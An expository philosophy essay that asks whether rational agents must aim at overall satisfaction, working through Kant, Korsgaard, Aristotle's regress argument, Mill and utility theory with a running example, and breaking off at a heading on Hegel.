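# Must a rational agent aim at its overall satisfaction, and could that aim fix a utility function?

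## Desires, ends, overall satisfaction and utility

Practical reason is reasoning about what to do, as theoretical reason is reasoning about what to believe. Almost everyone who writes about practical reason accepts that a rational agent takes suitable means to its ends, which philosophers call instrumental rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), this is by nearly any reckoning an important part of practical rationality, and some philosophers have argued that it is the whole. But the principle leaves open which ends an agent should have, and what the agent should do when two of them compete for the same money or time.

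An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, though the word usually means a person. Agents nearly always want more than they can get. One philosophical tradition holds that reason therefore requires an agent to form an idea of its overall satisfaction and to rank each desire by what it adds to that whole. A rival tradition holds that a rational agent sets its ends freely and needs no such overarching end. Decision theory, the formal study of the reasoning behind choices, describes a rational agent's preferences by assigning numbers to its options. A further question is whether the idea of overall satisfaction is exact enough to supply those numbers.

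Suppose that an agent, Mara, wants three things: to finish a book, to look after her father and to go on climbing. She must spend the coming year in a cottage, in her father's town or in a mountain village. If only one of her desires counted, she would know what to choose, and also what to choose if her first choice fell through:

| If only this counted | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
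| Finishing the book | cottage | town | village |
| Looking after her father | town | village | cottage |
| Climbing | village | cottage | town |

Each place comes first once, second once and last once, so Mara cannot decide from the table alone. She needs a method for getting from three rankings to one choice, and philosophers disagree about what conditions that method must meet for her to be rational.

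### Desires and ends

A desire is a psychological state of wanting something. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, describes it as an item in a person's natural psychology, "an urge, or an attraction, or a disposition to find the object pleasurable". Desires vary in strength, and they can conflict without anyone reasoning badly. For example, it is sane to want to see the dentist and also to want not to.

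An end is something the agent has committed itself to bringing about. Korsgaard takes the distinction between willing something and merely wanting it from Immanuel Kant. To will something is to set oneself to cause it, and so to settle on using the means. If Mara merely wants to finish the book, she can let the year pass without writing a page and not be irrational for that alone. But if finishing the book is her end and she still does nothing towards it, she has failed by her own standard.

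A person can also desire, but not intend, what they believe to be impossible. In *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, Brunero repeats an example from the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, in which a person desires an immediate end to global warming while believing that, as the world is, it cannot happen.

The strength of a desire also does not settle its priority. Korsgaard distinguishes the weight a desire has going into deliberation from its rank afterwards. Climbing may be Mara's strongest desire, and she may still have good reason to rank it last, because pursuing it would mean giving up too much else.

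### Satisfaction, taken singly and as a whole

"Satisfaction" has two senses. A desire is objectively satisfied when the desired thing comes about. In Korsgaard's example, a painter wants a picture to hang in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. If it hangs there, the desire is objectively satisfied, even if the painter never finds out. Subjective satisfaction is the pleasure of knowing or believing that the desired thing has come about. It is narrower than pleasure in general, since the pleasure of a hot bath need not come from any such knowledge or belief.

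Korsgaard retells a story that John Rawls used to tell his classes. A man is leaving for a war that he may not survive, and the devil offers him a choice. Either his family will thrive while he is told that they are miserable, or they will be miserable while he is told that they are thriving. Whichever he picks, he will forget the bargain. A man who aimed at subjective satisfaction would choose the false good news. Korsgaard thinks that this gets things backwards. The good news could please him only because he cares how his family really fares, and that concern favours the choice that lets them thrive. The story is persuasive against making the pleasant belief one's whole aim, but it does not rule out wanting both the belief and the fact, as most people presumably do.

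Overall satisfaction is the satisfaction of an agent's desires taken together. Kant and G. W. F. Hegel call it happiness, and Korsgaard calls it maximum satisfaction, but the two terms don't mean quite the same thing. In a passage that Korsgaard quotes, Kant defines happiness as "the sum of satisfaction of all inclinations", which, taken literally, would mean having everything one wants. Mara cannot have that anywhere. The most she can have is the set of desired things that can exist together and that gives the greatest total satisfaction. Korsgaard calls this the maximum compossible set ("compossible" means possible together).

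Talk of the greatest total, though, requires a way to add up satisfied desires. Counting them is not enough, because nobody thinks that a desire for a second cup of tea counts as much as a desire for a father's recovery. The agent needs weights, which are numbers that represent how much one desire counts against another when the agent combines them. Much of the later argument is about where these weights could come from.

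### Dominant and inclusive ends

An agent has a master end if it ranks one end above all its particular ends and uses it to settle conflicts among them. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, he assumed that the highest good is desirable for itself, that it is not desirable for the sake of some other good, and that all other goods are desirable for its sake. He also thought that everyone would agree to call it *eudaimonia*, or happiness.

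Agreeing on a name for the final end settles very little about what it is. Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, argued that Aristotle had confused two conceptions of such an end. A dominant end is a single thing, such as pleasure, to which everything else is a means. An inclusive end consists of several things, each of which the agent wants for its own sake. Hardie's examples of lives ruled by a single passion were Disraeli's political ambition and Henry James's devotion to the novel, and he considered such lives exceptional. An inclusive end is more ordinary. A person notices that some desires matter more than others, that some take more to satisfy, and that satisfying one may help or hinder another, and so plans to satisfy at least the most important of them as fully as possible. On this understanding, the desire for happiness is a desire for "the orderly and harmonious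 gratification of desires".

Hardie thought that Aristotle should have defined happiness in this inclusive way but, apart from occasional insights, did not, because he gave the supreme place to philosophy. Hardie objected that the best life for a human being cannot lie in getting one thing and losing all the others, however fine that one thing is.

If finishing the book were Mara's dominant end, she would go to the cottage, and she would visit her father only if that helped her to write. If her end is inclusive, and covers the book, her father and the climbing, she still does not know where to live, because she knows its parts but not yet how much of one is worth giving up for another.

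A person can also plan without a dominant end. Hardie observed that some people work from a list of priorities, some give several objects equal consideration, and some even plan not to plan. He suggested that anyone who can reflect that pursuing one object too hard may endanger others already plans his or her own life now and then. This result is modest, since Mara can notice that her desires interfere with each other without having found a single end by which to rank them.

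### Utility functions

To prefer one option to another, such as the cottage to the town, is to regard it as more desirable, or more worth choosing. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the basic result that, for a finite set of options, such numbers exist exactly when the agent's ranking compares every pair of options and contains no cycles. This result does not settle whether reason demands such a ranking.

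The numbers 3, 2 and 1 for cottage, town and village represent Mara's ranking for the book alone, and so do 900, 2 and 1. Such a utility function is ordinal: only the order of the numbers matters. One cannot do much arithmetic with these numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with two gambles. The first gives even chances of prizes with utilities 2 and 4, an average of 3. The second gives even chances of 0 and 5, an average of 2.5, so the first looks better. But since only order matters, 10 can replace 5, as it is still the highest of the four numbers. The second gamble's average then rises to 5, and it looks better than the first, although the ranking of the prizes hasn't changed.

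A cardinal utility function carries more information, because the sizes of the differences matter as well. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed to measure those differences with lotteries. In the encyclopedia's illustration, somebody likes a holiday in Cardiff better than one in Bangkok, and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. To find out how much better, construct a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. Suppose that this happens when the chance of Cardiff is three in four. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. Then

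u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If the person had been indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a one in twenty chance of Cardiff and Amsterdam otherwise, Bangkok would have been barely better than Amsterdam. The method assumes that people value a lottery at its expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which further conditions on preference would justify this assumption.

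The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok must be 4, and the new function is u′ = 4u + 1. Any positive multiple of u, plus any constant, would represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. Rescaling preserves the ratios of differences, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales. It doesn't generally preserve the ratios of the utilities themselves. Bangkok has four times Amsterdam's utility on the new scale, but the ratio is undefined on the old scale because Amsterdam has 0. A holiday therefore has no absolute amount of utility, and anyone who wants to add utilities from different scales must say how the units compare.

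These numbers represent preferences and do not measure pleasure, although the word "utility" once suggested it. The economists John Hicks and Roy Allen argued in 1934 for dropping cardinal utility to rid economics of the psychology of pleasure. According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cardinal utility of Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern was very different from the older kind, because they started from preferences and constructed the numbers to fit.

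The explanation can also run in the opposite direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes both approaches. A theorist may take utility as basic and work out from it what an agent should prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive utilities from them. If Mara already ranks the three places, all things considered, she has an ordinal utility function without any appeal to overall satisfaction. The idea of overall satisfaction would help only if she could use it to get from her three desires to a ranking she did not already have.

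### Three claims to keep apart

Writers on this subject often run together three claims:

1. Reason requires an agent to weigh its desires against one another.
2. Reason requires an agent to take overall satisfaction as its master end.
3. The idea of overall satisfaction determines a utility function.

Claim 1 is the least controversial. Korsgaard's version requires balancing, which means considering how pursuing one project affects one's others. She sees this requirement even in ordinary thrift, where an agent has reason to save time and money on one project because its other projects need them.

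Accepting claim 2 more or less commits a person to claim 1, since nobody can work out what a desire adds to the whole without weighing it against the rest. But a person can accept claim 1 without accepting claim 2. Mara might decide that her father's needs come first for as long as he is ill, however much the cottage would help the book, and let the book and the climbing compete for the remaining time. She would then have considered all three desires and how each choice affects the others, without asking which place would give her the most satisfaction overall. Korsgaard allows for this, since on her view some reasons may be unconditional, or may take absolute priority over others, and balancing need not then consist in maximizing anything.

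A person could also accept claims 1 and 2 but not claim 3. People aim at a happy life, and give things up for it, without supposing that one possible life is happier than another by a definite amount, or even that every pair of lives can be compared. Claim 3 could also be true while claim 2 was false. If someone found an exact measure of Mara's overall satisfaction, she could see which of the three places scored highest and still ask why she should go there when her father needs her in town.

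## Kant on happiness as a total and on the free choice of ends

Both sides in this dispute can quote Immanuel Kant. He thought that every human being has happiness as an end, and that the idea of happiness unites all of a person's inclinations in one sum. He also thought that nobody can say exactly what this sum contains, and that a person can have an end only by making it his or her own. These claims are not obviously consistent. An inclination, for Kant, is a desire that depends on sensation and arises from some need. He thought that reason can also produce desires, so not every desire is an inclination.

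### The man with gout

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant claims that everyone's strongest inclination is to happiness, because the idea of happiness unites all the inclinations. But he adds that pursuing happiness usually requires a person to go against some inclinations, and that nobody can form a definite and reliable concept of the total satisfaction of all inclinations.

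Kant's example is a man with gout, a painful joint disease that rich food can make worse. The man knows what pleasure a good dinner will give him and that he can have it tonight, but the happiness that people expect from health is vague in both respects. Kant is not surprised that a definite inclination can outweigh a "wavering idea". If the man eats the dinner, he reckons that he has at least not sacrificed tonight's pleasure to an expectation that may be groundless.

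Kant uses the example to argue that even if the inclination to happiness fails to move the man, he still has a duty to promote his happiness, since discontented people are more easily tempted to do wrong. Korsgaard finds the example muddled. If the man has good reason to doubt that health would make him happy, then to that extent it is rational for him to eat the dinner, and neither prudence nor a duty to promote his happiness forbids it. She suspects that Kant was thinking of a man whose doubt that health leads to happiness is just a rationalization for eating the food he wants. But that man could use the same excuse equally well against the duty.

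This seems right about duty. But the example also raises a difficulty that remains even if the man is perfectly honest with himself. Kant imagines that health may not count for much in the man's reckoning. If nothing settles how much health ought to count, a doctor who proves to the man that he will be in pain next week still cannot prove that the pain outweighs the dinner.

### Skill, prudence and morality

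In Kant's terminology, an imperative states what someone ought to do, given that they do not automatically do what reason recommends. Kant distinguishes three kinds of imperative.

A rule of skill gives the means to an end that a person may or may not have. Kant remarks that a physician's rules for curing a patient and a poisoner's rules for killing one are equally good, considered purely as rules of skill, if they work. A counsel of prudence gives the means to one's own happiness, which Kant thinks all human beings actually have as an end, by "a natural necessity". Rules of skill and counsels of prudence are both hypothetical imperatives, since they apply to a person only because of something else that the person wills. A command of morality is categorical, because it applies whatever else the person wills.

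Kant notes that someone may be good at using other people for his purposes and yet unable to unite those purposes to his own lasting advantage. Such a man is clever and sly, but on the whole imprudent. So prudence in this sense involves fitting one's aims together, which is close to what Korsgaard calls balancing.

To see why rules of skill can be exact, suppose someone wants to divide a line in half. In geometry, the secure way to do this is to draw two arcs from the endpoints. A person who knows this and fully wills to divide the line will also will to draw the arcs, insofar as reason governs their conduct. Kant calls this step analytic because it follows from the idea of willing an end, as opposed to merely wanting it. The only substantial work is finding the means, which are already known from geometry.

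The argument for a counsel of prudence has the same form. Anyone who wills an end wills the necessary means to it, in so far as they are rational. Everyone wills happiness, so everyone, in so far as they are rational, wills the necessary means to happiness. Kant doesn't dispute this inference, and he says that prudence would coincide with skill if only it were easy to supply a definite concept of happiness. But no particular action follows from the conclusion. Mara can accept that she should do whatever happiness requires and still not know whether that means the cottage, the town or the village.

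She can have advice from experience instead. Kant mentions diet, frugality, politeness and restraint, which promote people's welfare on average. Mara may be an exception, whereas the construction with the two arcs works for every line. Kant concludes that counsels of prudence, strictly speaking, do not command anything.

### Wealth, knowledge, long life and health

Kant supports this conclusion with four examples of things that people commonly expect to make them happy. Someone who wills wealth may bring worry, envy and harassment on himself. Someone who wills knowledge may only see more clearly the evils he cannot avoid, or add new needs to desires that already give him enough trouble. A long life might be a long misery. Even health is doubtful, since bodily discomfort has often kept people from excesses that perfect health would have allowed.

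These cases differ. The rich man gets what he wanted, but its side effects spoil it, and much the same is true of the healthy man who ruins himself. The man who acquires knowledge may end up judging the result by desires he did not have when he started. A long life is good or bad depending on what fills it, so nobody can know that a longer one would be better without knowing what it would contain.

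Forman, in *Kant's Moderate Cynicism and the Harmony between Virtue and Worldly Happiness*, thinks that for Kant reason does not even counsel people to pursue wealth and health. This is stronger than reading Kant as saying only that they are fallible means to happiness that are still sensible to pursue. The counsels that Kant does accept assume very little about how the world will go. A frugal person, for example, changes his own habits and does not need favorable circumstances. Forman's reading may go too far, because diet is one of Kant's own counsels, and it is hard to see why anyone would recommend a diet except for health.

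Forman finds a further reason for pessimism in Kant's essays on history, which owe much to Rousseau. Animals want what instinct leads them to want, but human beings can compare a new fruit with foods they already like, and so come to enjoy things for which they had no instinct. In time they come to desire luxuries. Reason therefore adds to the desires that a plan for happiness must satisfy, and Kant remarks in the *Groundwork* that instinct would have been a safer guide to happiness than reason.

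### Ignorance of the means and lack of a settled total

Kant says that a person would have to be omniscient to determine what would make him truly happy. This suggests that there is a fact about which life would be happiest for Mara, but she doesn't know enough to find it. Kant also says that a person cannot state, consistently with himself, what he really wishes and wills. That seems to be a different problem, about what the person wants rather than how to get it.

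Kant expresses this difficulty by calling happiness an ideal of imagination, not of reason. People learn what they enjoy bit by bit, from experience, but the idea of happiness requires an absolute whole, a maximum of well-being now and in every future condition. Nobody has ever experienced such a whole, and knowing what one enjoys separately is not enough to work out how to put one together.

Suppose an infallible adviser tells Mara what would happen in each place. At the cottage she would finish the book, and her father would be lonely. In town she would write half of it and see him every day. In the village she would climb better than ever, write very little and visit him twice. Even knowing this, Mara may be unable to say which year would contain the most satisfaction, because she has never settled how a finished book compares with her father's company. More details about the three years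 might help her think about this, but they would not settle it by themselves.

The difference affects whether overall satisfaction could yield a utility function. If Mara lacks only the forecasts, she can use the standard method from decision theory and give each possible outcome a probability, then average the utilities, as in the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. In that case she has a utility function and is unsure only about which option does best by it. But if she has no settled idea of the total, she has no utilities to average.

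Kant's argument seems to involve both problems. As Forman reads him, reason has to make a single end out of many inclinations, without starting from an idea of happiness of its own. The agent would have to know which inclinations to satisfy and in what order, and Forman adds that there is no reason to think the inclinations could form a coherent whole. (Hegel later took up this demand for a whole.) If Forman is right, omniscience might not help, since there might be no coherent whole to know.

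### Number, degree and duration

Kant comes closest to a measure of happiness in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), where he describes happiness as the satisfaction of all our inclinations in their number, degree and duration. He also says that reason enables us to consider what is desirable "in respect of our whole state", and so to resist what attracts us at the moment.

It is tempting to treat this as a formula. Say that the cottage would satisfy one of Mara's desires to degree 9 out of 10 for ten months, and that the town would satisfy two of her desires to degree 4 for twelve months each. If she multiplies degree by months and adds the results, the town wins:

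cottage: 9 × 10 = 90

town: (4 × 12) + (4 × 12) = 96.

But she might think one deep satisfaction is worth more than several shallow ones, and so square the degrees before multiplying. The cottage then wins by 810 to 384. Kant gives no reason in his description to prefer either calculation, and he doesn't explain there where the degrees come from.

Kant was describing complete happiness, which requires no trade-offs between the number of inclinations satisfied, the degree of satisfaction and its duration. Someone whose every inclination was fully and permanently satisfied would have the most possible of all three. Trade-offs arise only when a person cannot have everything, as is true of anyone who needs to rank desires. Kant's definition of the ideal case doesn't determine which of two imperfect lives is closer to it.

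### Happiness as a sum and happiness as contentment

Kant did not always mean the same thing by "happiness". Korsgaard says his remarks about it are not entirely consistent, and she quotes a different definition from his later *Metaphysics of Morals*.

| Work | What happiness is |
|---|---|
| *Critique of Pure Reason* | satisfaction of all inclinations in number, degree and duration |
| *Groundwork*, on the man with gout | the sum of satisfaction of all inclinations |
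| *Groundwork*, on prudence | a maximum of well-being, now and in every future condition |
| *Metaphysics of Morals* | satisfaction with one's state, provided one is assured that it will last |

Being satisfied with one's state is a kind of contentment, which differs from having one's inclinations satisfied. A person may be content with many wants unfulfilled, or may have everything he wants and be miserable because he expects to lose it.

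The difference affects what a person should do. According to Forman, Kant thought that our best chance of something like happiness lies in being willing to do without luxuries, though not in actively denying ourselves them. If happiness is contentment, this is plainly good advice, since someone who needs less is less often disappointed. If happiness is a sum of satisfied inclinations, the advice is much less clearly good, because losing an inclination also removes something that could have added to the sum. Mara might become more content by ceasing to care about climbing, but it would be odd to tell her that she had thereby got more of what she wanted.

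### Do people will happiness or only desire it?

Even if Kant could say exactly what happiness is, he would still need to explain why it should settle conflicts among a person's other ends. In the *Groundwork* he says that all human beings have happiness as an end by natural necessity. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, in a passage that Korsgaard quotes, he says that other people can force me to perform actions as means to an end, but can never force me to have the end: "only I can make something my end". Mara's brother can pressure her into moving to town and cooking their father's meals, but he cannot make their father's welfare her end.

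In this passage, Kant contrasts free choice with constraint by other people and doesn't mention nature. Korsgaard argues that free choice rules out constraint by nature just as much. Kant held that a free will is one that no outside law determines, and that rational beings must regard their own wills as free. An end that nature had given them would seem to conflict with this.

She therefore raises a dilemma about what "natural necessity" could mean. Suppose first that people necessarily will happiness, at least when no duty stands in the way. Then they have one end that they did not freely choose, which contradicts Kant's account of what it is to have an end.

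If instead people merely cannot help desiring happiness, they remain free to choose their ends, but Korsgaard thinks that prudence then has no special standing. People cannot help desiring food and warmth either, and Kant has no separate class of imperatives for those. More seriously, hypothetical imperatives apply to what a person wills, and merely desiring something, even permanently, doesn't commit anyone to taking the means to it. The desire for happiness would also be only one desire among others. If Mara desires both happiness and climbing, it doesn't follow that she ought to give up climbing whenever the two conflict.

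Korsgaard adds that the last problem would remain even if people did necessarily will happiness. An end that everyone has is not thereby an end that everyone ought to put first, and she finds no argument in Kant that it is. A principle that told people to prefer happiness to every other end would not even fit his classification. It would apply whatever else they happened to want, unlike a hypothetical imperative, and it would give way to morality, unlike a categorical one. (She goes on to deny more generally that reason requires anyone to maximize satisfaction.)

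In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that one's own happiness cannot be an end that is also a duty, because everyone unavoidably seeks it. So perhaps people always pursue happiness, as they see it, when duty permits. Korsgaard replies that an imperative makes sense only for beings who can fail to follow it, which Kant himself accepted. If unavoidably seeking happiness rules out a duty to seek it, it also rules out an imperative of prudence to do so.

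Kant's two claims are compatible if people necessarily will happiness in general but freely decide what their happiness consists of. Mara would then be free to make the book part of her happiness or leave it out. But if her happiness is just whatever collection of ends she has chosen, she cannot consult it to find out which ends to choose.

### How much freedom Kant needed

Another possible response is that Kant never gave people as much freedom over their ends as Korsgaard assumes. Perhaps he thought that people are free to act against their happiness only when morality demands it. Jens Timmermann defends a similar view, which Reath describes and disagrees with in *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*. According to Timmermann, inclination determines a person's non-moral ends, and practical reason serves only to find the means. People set such ends freely only in the sense that they could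 reject them on moral grounds.

If Kant thought that people can act against their happiness only for moral reasons, he could say that nature gives everyone the end of happiness without denying that the will is free. But this view has trouble with his example of the man with gout. Morality doesn't demand that the man eat the dinner, so he can't knowingly eat it against his happiness. If he eats it, he must believe that it serves his happiness, and his only possible fault is miscalculation. A person then can't knowingly violate prudence. A defender of this reading might accept that and point out that Kant says counsels of prudence cannot strictly command. But the reason Kant gives there is that nobody knows what happiness requires, not that nobody can choose against it.

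Reath gives reason a larger part in the choice of non-moral ends. These are ends that reason permits but does not require, such as improving one's Italian, writing a book or having children. He cites Kant's description of humanity as the capacity to set oneself any end at all, and Kant's remarks about cultivating an aptitude for all sorts of ends. He aims to work out a Kantian account of how people adopt non-moral ends, whether or not Kant held it himself.

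On this account, setting an end has two parts. The first is evaluation, in which a person considers whether the end is worth adopting. Reason supplies standards for this deliberation, not the end itself. The person should examine the end's merits critically, be able to give reasons for it, reach judgements that are stable over time and check them against other people's. The second part is commitment. Adopting the end gives the person an additional reason to pursue it, beyond those that made it seem worthwhile, and this reason lasts until the person gives up the end. Before Mara decides to write her book, she has reasons to think that it would be worth writing. Afterwards she also has a reason to take it into account when she plans her year, because she has made it her end.

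Reath expects objections from followers of Hume, who think desire settles final ends and reason has nothing to add. He also expects them from intuitionists, who think some ends are valuable independently of anyone's interests and reason discovers which. He concedes to the Humeans that non-moral ends get their appeal from desire and interest. But he thinks good reasons are those that survive properly conducted deliberation, so a person can still be wrong about what is worth pursuing.

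If this works, a person can set ends rationally without first asking how much they would add to overall happiness. But it gives Mara no way to rank her ends. The book, her father and the climbing might all pass Reath's tests, and each commitment would then give her a reason to make room for it. Later theories of choosing ends address whether a person can resolve such conflicts without a master end.

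### Herman on happiness and the one end of the will

In *The Will and its Objects*, Herman rejects an assumption behind the dilemma, that people choose their ends the way they choose their actions. On her reading of Kant, people choose actions for the sake of ends, but they don't choose the ends themselves, at least not directly. For example, someone who has the end of climbing Mount Whitney has a reason to buy new boots and can choose to buy them. A desire becomes an end when the person comes to represent its object as good, and not merely as pleasing.

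On this view, happiness is a poor guide. Herman agrees that people form an idea of their happiness as a scheme of preferences. They learn to encourage some desires and suppress others to suit the scheme, and they can work out how to satisfy as much of it as possible. But the scheme attracts them only because the thought of it pleases them, as the thought of an apple might. She writes that principles for maximizing satisfaction may be sound strategies, but they give no reason to act if the desires themselves do not. So if none of Mara's three desires gives her a reason to act, adding them up would not produce one.

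Herman does think that there is one end in everything a rational being wills. She compares the will to a teacher's power to give grades, which is a power to grade by merit. A teacher who takes bribes still uses this power but misuses it, because the standard of merit makes it the power it is. In the same way, she argues, the will is a power to act for good reasons, and anyone who wills anything is subject to the standard of good reasons whether they like it or not. She identifies this standard with the moral law and the corresponding end with rational nature itself.

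This affects the first half of Korsgaard's dilemma, because a necessary end need not threaten freedom if it comes from what the will is. Herman thinks that a will without such an end would have to take its ends from outside, for example from nature or the principle of happiness. So happiness is objectionable as a necessary end because of its source. The argument depends, however, on the claim that the law of the will is the moral law, which Herman assumes for the sake of argument and leaves to be shown elsewhere. Someone who doubts that claim could accept the comparison with grading and still ask why the standard for acting well should be a moral one.

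The end she describes also works differently from overall satisfaction. Rational nature limits what people may do and shapes the ends they adopt by requiring them to take the well-being of persons into account, but a person can't produce more or less of it by choosing well. Herman (2007) notes that Kant recognized only two ends that everyone is obliged to have, one's own rational perfection and the happiness of others. Mara is therefore obliged to make her father's happiness an end, but not her own. That gives her a reason to take his loneliness seriously wherever she lives, but it doesn't show that she must move to town, since she might be able to arrange good company for him from the cottage.

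## Arguments that a rational agent needs one overall end

On Reath's account, Mara can have three ends and no way to rank them. Some philosophers would call this a fault in her, not just an inconvenience, because they think a rational agent needs one end above the rest. Aristotle argues for this from the fact that people want some things for the sake of others, John Stuart Mill from conflicts between principles, and T. H. Green from the fact that all of a person's desires belong to one self.

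### The regress argument

Early in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that if there is some end that we want for itself, and because of which we want everything else, then this end must be the highest good. He adds that we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, because the process would then go on for ever and our desire would be "empty and vain". Many readers have found this argument in the passage:

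1. An agent wants some things for the sake of others.
2. It cannot want everything for the sake of something else, because its desires would then be empty.
3. So every chain of things that it wants for the sake of others ends in something that it wants for itself.
4. So there is one thing that it wants for itself, and for the sake of which it wants everything else.

Premise 2 is plausible. Suppose that Mara wanted boots only for climbing, climbing only for fitness, fitness only for some further thing, and so on without end. Each item would have a point only if the next one did, and none would have a point of its own. A circular chain has the same problem. Someone who works only to eat, and eats only to be able to work, has no reason to start doing either. Strictly speaking, premise 2 implies only that the agent wants at least one thing for its own sake. But the same argument applies to each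 chain separately, so step 3 seems safe.

Step 4 is the problem. In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe accused Aristotle of invalidly inferring, from the claim that every chain stops somewhere, that all chains stop at the same place. Peter Geach made the same charge soon afterwards, comparing the inference to arguing that since every boy loves some girl, there must be one girl whom every boy loves.

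The mistake is about the order of "every" and "some". Let S(c, e) mean that chain c stops at end e. Then the two steps are

step 3: for every c, there is an e such that S(c, e)

step 4: there is an e such that, for every c, S(c, e).

Step 4 implies step 3, but not the other way round, as Mara's case shows. She buys a laptop to finish the book, a rail pass to look after her father and boots to climb. If she wants to do each of these three things for its own sake, all her chains stop, but at three different ends.

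Aristotle may not have made this mistake. His sentence begins with "if", so it can be read as describing what would follow if there were one final end, without claiming that there is one. On this reading, he avoids the fallacy, but step 4 has no argument to support it.

J. L. Ackrill offered a more ambitious defence in his lecture *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*. He thought that Aristotle's final end was inclusive, in Hardie's sense. If a person wants several things, each for its own sake, Ackrill suggested that one compound end contains them all, and that the person also wants each of them for the sake of the compound. On this view, we can do something for the sake of an end because it is part of that end, as well as because it is a means to it. Buying a putter is a means to playing golf, while putting is part of playing golf, but a golfer does both for the sake of playing golf. In the same way,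 a person might look after a parent for the sake of a good life without treating the parent as a means to anything.

The things people love for themselves can be parts of a final end, so that end need not compete with them. But whether this defends step 4 depends on what the compound is. If it is just a list of everything Mara wants for itself, she has one automatically, but she may not want the whole compound. Someone can want to marry Anna and also want to marry Ben without wanting to marry both. And when items on the list conflict, the list doesn't determine which to drop.

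The compound could instead be an arrangement. Someone with an idea of a good holiday can tell when there has been too much golf, because the idea includes some sense of how much golf belongs in it. A similar idea of a good life could help Mara choose between the three places. However, the regress argument does not show that she must have such an idea, since her chains would stop without it.

A defender of Ackrill could reply that Mara's ends are commitments and not just desires, and that there is something wrong with committing to two ends she knows exclude each other. So a rational agent's ends must at least fit together into one plan. I think this is the most the argument can support, and it is less than a master end. Mara could write in the mornings and see her father in the afternoons, or see him every day this year and write next year. Both plans are consistent, so she can't determine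 which is better from consistency alone.

Aristotle gives a different reason in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where he says that anyone who can live by their own choice should set up some target for living well, such as honour, wealth or culture, and that failing to organize one's life around an end is a sign of great folly. This is good practical advice for many people, because those who never think about their lives as a whole tend to neglect things they care about. But Mara could avoid such neglect by reviewing her three ends every few months.

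### Mill's umpire

Mill's argument, in *A System of Logic*, does not depend on means and ends. He says that there must be some standard for judging how good various ends are, and that there can be only one:

1. If an agent has several ultimate principles, the same action may be right by one of them and wrong by another.
2. To decide such a case, the agent needs a more general principle that settles which of the two prevails.
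3. But then the two principles were not ultimate.
4. So an agent can have only one ultimate principle.

Mill calls the more general principle an "umpire". Mara might hold both that she should finish what she starts and that she should care for her family. The cottage is then right by the first principle and wrong by the second, and on Mill's view she needs a third principle to decide between them.

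The third principle need not be an end, though. Suppose Mara decides that family comes first in an emergency and that unfinished work comes first otherwise. This rule settles the conflict, and it is more general than either principle, since it refers to both. But it doesn't describe anything for her to bring about. People don't aim at the priority of family over work in the way they aim at a finished book. So even if premise 2 is true and Mara has an ultimate principle, she may not have a master end.

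Premise 2 may not be true either. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, thought that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others. When these duties conflict, people have to judge which is more pressing in the circumstances, and on his view no further principle supports that judgement. A follower of Mill could object that such a judgement is just a guess. But the umpire's decisions also require judgement, because someone has to decide whether a father's bad cold counts as an emergency. If every judgement needed a further principle to support it, the series of principles would never end.

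Much of the appeal of Mill's argument comes from the thought that comparing two things requires a third by which to measure both. Taken literally, this is false, because a carpenter can find out which of two planks is longer by laying them side by side. A ruler is useful if the planks are in different towns, or if she wants to know how much longer one is.

Mara must compare a finished book and a father's company in some respect, even though they do not seem to have anything in common that she could compare, as planks have length. Perhaps she asks which matters more in her life, or which is more worth choosing now. But is this respect a common standard in Mill's sense?

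If the standard for comparing ends can simply be which is more worth choosing, Mill's argument proves very little. Anyone who compares two ends can say they are asking which is more worth choosing. "Do whatever is most worth doing" is then an ultimate principle that everyone accepts, including those who think there are many separate goods, and it doesn't help Mara until she has made the comparison. If the standard must instead be something like an amount of satisfaction, which she could find in each option separately and then compare, it would help her. But the carpenter's case shows that comparing does not in general require such a standard, and Mill gives no special reason why comparing ends should.

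Barter is a closer analogy than carpentry. Two farmers can agree to exchange a sheep for six sacks of barley without having any money or any idea of what money is. If enough farmers trade, somebody may introduce prices, which make trading easier and summarize what people were already willing to exchange. Mara might likewise know that she would give up a month of climbing to spend a fortnight with her father. If she makes many such judgements and they fit together, a theorist could assign numbers to represent them, as Ramsey did with preferences between lotteries. The common scale would then come from her comparisons and could not have been necessary for making them. (Whether a rational agent's judgements must fit together in this way is a separate matter.)

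Mill does have a point about honesty, because an agent with several principles and no way to settle conflicts between them can always find one that supports what it already wanted to do. Mara may remember her duty to her father on days when the writing goes badly, and her duty to finish things on days when he is being difficult. Committing in advance to a way of resolving these conflicts will make such excuses harder, but a fixed timetable would protect her just as well as a single end.

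Even if Mill's argument worked, it would not show that Mara should aim at her own overall satisfaction, because his standard is the happiness of all sentient beings. He also says that this happiness justifies and should control all other ends, though it is not the only end. By that standard, Mara might have to go to town because her father would gain more than she would lose, whatever she would have chosen for her own sake.

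### Hegel on happiness and arbitrary choice

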